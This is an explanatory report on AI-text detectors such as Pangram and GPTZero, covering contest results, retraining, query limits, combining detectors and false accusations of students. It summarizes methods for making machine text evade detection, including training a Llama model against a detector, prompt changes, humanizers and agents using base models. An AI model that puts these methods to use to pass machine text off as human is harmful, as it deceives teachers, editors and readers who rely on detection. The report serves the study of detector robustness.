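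For the 2026 contest, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small Llama model by rewarding it for low scores from a detector they had built to resemble one of the best PAN entries of 2025. Training raised the share of the model's texts that got past that detector from 1.5% to 98.5%. But their two submissions came only sixth and seventh against the contest's detectors, which they had not seen. They conclude that the model's skill at evading detection transferred only partially, though the ranks don't show how many texts got through.

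Entrants who did no such training finished ahead of them. Galat and Rizoiu took the top five places by changing what they asked the model to write (*UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, 2026). They measure evasion by a "fool rate", which runs from 0 (no text gets past a detector) to 1 (all of it does). The best entry in 2024 reached 0.05 against a panel of PAN detectors, and the best in 2025 reached 0.65.

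The builders have improved as well. The detector that came second at PAN 2026 averaged 0.974 out of 1 on five measures of performance.

In June 2026 a journalist found a weakness in Pangram, a commercial detector, and produced 588 samples of machine text to exploit it, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. That figure applies only to samples aimed at a known weakness, and the journalist was still fairly impressed with how well the detector held up. In September, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) reported in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* that AI agents using a base model cut the detection rate of Pangram's version 4 from 77% to 24%.

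### How well retraining works

A company that learns of an evasion can add examples of it to its detector's training data. For *DAMAGE* (2025), Pangram's researchers sorted 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools into three tiers by quality. After Pangram retrained its detector on humanized text, its detection rate for such text rose from 73% to 94%, while GPTZero caught 35% in the same test. *DAMAGE* reports that the retrained detector also worked on humanizers it had not seen in training. By August 2025, Pangram (2025) reported detection rates of 90% to 100% for each of 20 tools.

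That success did not last. Pangram (2026) said that version 3.3, released in May, caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as the previous version. Taken literally, this means the previous version had caught at most half of the texts in that test. Pangram does not publish the underlying rates. Either the humanizers had changed since August, or the company had found ones whose output was harder to detect.

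New language models cause the same problem even when no one is trying to evade detection. Pangram admitted in the same announcement that for "the last few weeks" its detector had passed some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It said version 3.3 improved detection more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7 and threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro, but again didn't give the rates themselves. The fix seems to have worked, since a slightly later build missed none of the texts written from plain prompts when Epoch AI tested it on the next Claude model and GPT-5.5.

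In this case, retraining restored detection of ordinary output within weeks. It may take longer when a model appears just after a detector update. Pangram released version 3.1 on 16 January 2026, version 3.2 six weeks later and version 3.3 eleven weeks after that. Version 4 followed before the company retired the version 3 series at the end of September. In November, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reported that version 4.1 had flagged 96.7% of fully machine-generated documents and no human-written ones.

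Deliberate evasion is a harder case. Galat and Rizoiu retrained a detector on text from the evasion methods that had won in 2025. The winning method had fooled an ordinary detector 57% to 99% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the text. It fooled the retrained detector at most 2.5% of the time, and made text easier to detect than leaving it undisguised. But their own best new method still succeeded 80% of the time. They expected to cut this to 20% by adding a kind of human writing that the detector had lacked, but it rose to 85%.

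The extra examples help explain that rise, because they taught the detector that people write in that way. None of the retrained detectors was trained on machine text from the new method. Pangram adds examples of that kind when it retrains on humanizers, but the experiment did not test whether they would have closed the gap. This comparison also used only 20 topics. It does show that training on earlier evasion methods gives little protection against a sufficiently different one.

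According to an August 2025 post by Pangram, the company did not release several internal models that detected humanized text almost perfectly, because they also flagged more human writing as machine-generated.

### Limits on queries

A company can make its detector harder to train against by limiting how often people can use it, but Pangram sells scores in bulk. According to its guide for programmers, *Inference API*, a single request can contain 1,000 blocks of up to 1,000 words each.

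Price partly limits training against Pangram's detector. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives a rate of five cents per 100 words for version 4, two to ten times the earlier price. At that rate, scoring a 500-word essay costs 25 cents, and a training run that needs scores for 100,000 such essays would cost $25,000. Someone could avoid this cost by training against a free substitute, as Tommasel and Rodriguez did, but the resulting text might not evade Pangram.

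A handful of queries may not help much. When Dhingra and Pruthi simply let an agent consult Pangram up to 15 times per text, Pangram's average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. The journalist at Indicator, who tested 2,154 samples, learned much more. A limit of a few dozen queries a day would therefore slow down an individual looking for a weakness, but it wouldn't stop people from using one that someone else has already published.

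### Asking several detectors

Evasive text that fools one detector may not fool another. The Galat and Rizoiu method that scored 0.85 against a retrained detector scored only 0.19 against a separate group of three. Another method scored 0.93 against the group and zero against the retrained detector. A school that ran both kinds of detector would catch most text from either method. But the first method also scored at least 0.57 against each of four other detectors, so adding more detectors doesn't guarantee that evasive text will be caught.

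Adding a second detector helps more if it misses different texts from the first. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations and GPTZero missed 24%. Only about 6% would get past both if their misses were independent, compared with 24% if they missed the same texts. Epoch AI's published totals don't show which is closer to the truth, though both detectors had the most trouble with scientific text from Gemini.

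The rule for combining two detectors' verdicts also matters. If a text counts as machine-generated when either detector flags it, the false positives of both count. If both must flag it, fewer human writers are wrongly flagged, but more machine text gets through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed on 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. An editor who required both detectors to agree would have dropped more than a fifth of the articles Pangram had flagged, without knowing how many of those flags were mistaken.

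General-purpose models could also serve as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* found that they rarely mistake human documents for machine ones, and that models with greater general capability do better at this task.

### What evasion does to the text

Evading a detector often makes the writing worse. Tommasel and Rodriguez's trained model wrote shorter and simpler texts with a smaller vocabulary. Pangram found that most of the humanized text it missed was so garbled that it barely resembled English, and mentions a student essay about "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." A teacher can notice such problems without a detector. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small language model made ChatGPT's answers more detectable, apparently because the second model added its own patterns.

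Disguising machine-generated text doesn't always damage it. Three language models judged text from Galat and Rizoiu's best method to be about as human as the undisguised version, though they did not judge whether it would suit a school essay. Answers from Dhingra and Pruthi's agents lost little or no quality on some tasks and more on others, but cost up to 30 times as much to produce. That expense would deter someone who wants 10,000 fake reviews more than someone who wants one good essay.

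### Who bears the errors

Until a detector catches up with the newest models and humanizers, people who use them benefit from its misses. Those misses hurt people who rely on the verdict, such as a teacher grading on a curve, and students who wrote their own essays and compete with those who didn't. Pangram has chosen to err toward misses and says it will not reduce them if that means more false accusations.

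Some false accusations still happen. Turnitin processed 65 million essays in three months of 2023. If students had written all of them, Pangram 3.3 would have wrongly flagged 13,000 at the 0.02% rate listed on its card for academic writing, and version 4 would have wrongly flagged about 2,700 at the 0.0041% rate the company claims. Each of those students would have had to prove they hadn't used AI. Verdicts can also change between versions. Pangram shipped a bug fix five days after releasing version 3.3 and told users that it might change up to 3% of predictions.

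A person who submits several texts is more likely to have at least one wrongly flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and confirmed that both rarely label human work as "AI". The error rates were much higher when a "Mixed" label also counted against the writer, and they were higher still when measured per applicant instead of per essay. If a college reads five essays from each applicant and wrongly flags 0.5% of essays, about 2.5% of honest applicants will have at least one flagged.

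People who use a chatbot lightly and within the rules may be most at risk from detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015, of which Pangram flagged none. After a chatbot lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after editing were 80% and 49%. But a humanizer reduced detection of fully machine-written abstracts to almost zero, far below the detection rates Pangram reports for the humanizers it has tested.

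Those flags are errors if an institution wants to know whether a chatbot wrote the text, but not if it wants to know whether one was used at all. Many journals allow light editing with a chatbot, so an author who follows their rules can be more likely to be accused than one who generates a whole abstract and disguises it. Pangram 3.3 labels "lightly" and "moderately" AI-assisted text separately from machine-generated text, but this helps authors who follow the rules only if the editor reading the result makes the same distinction.
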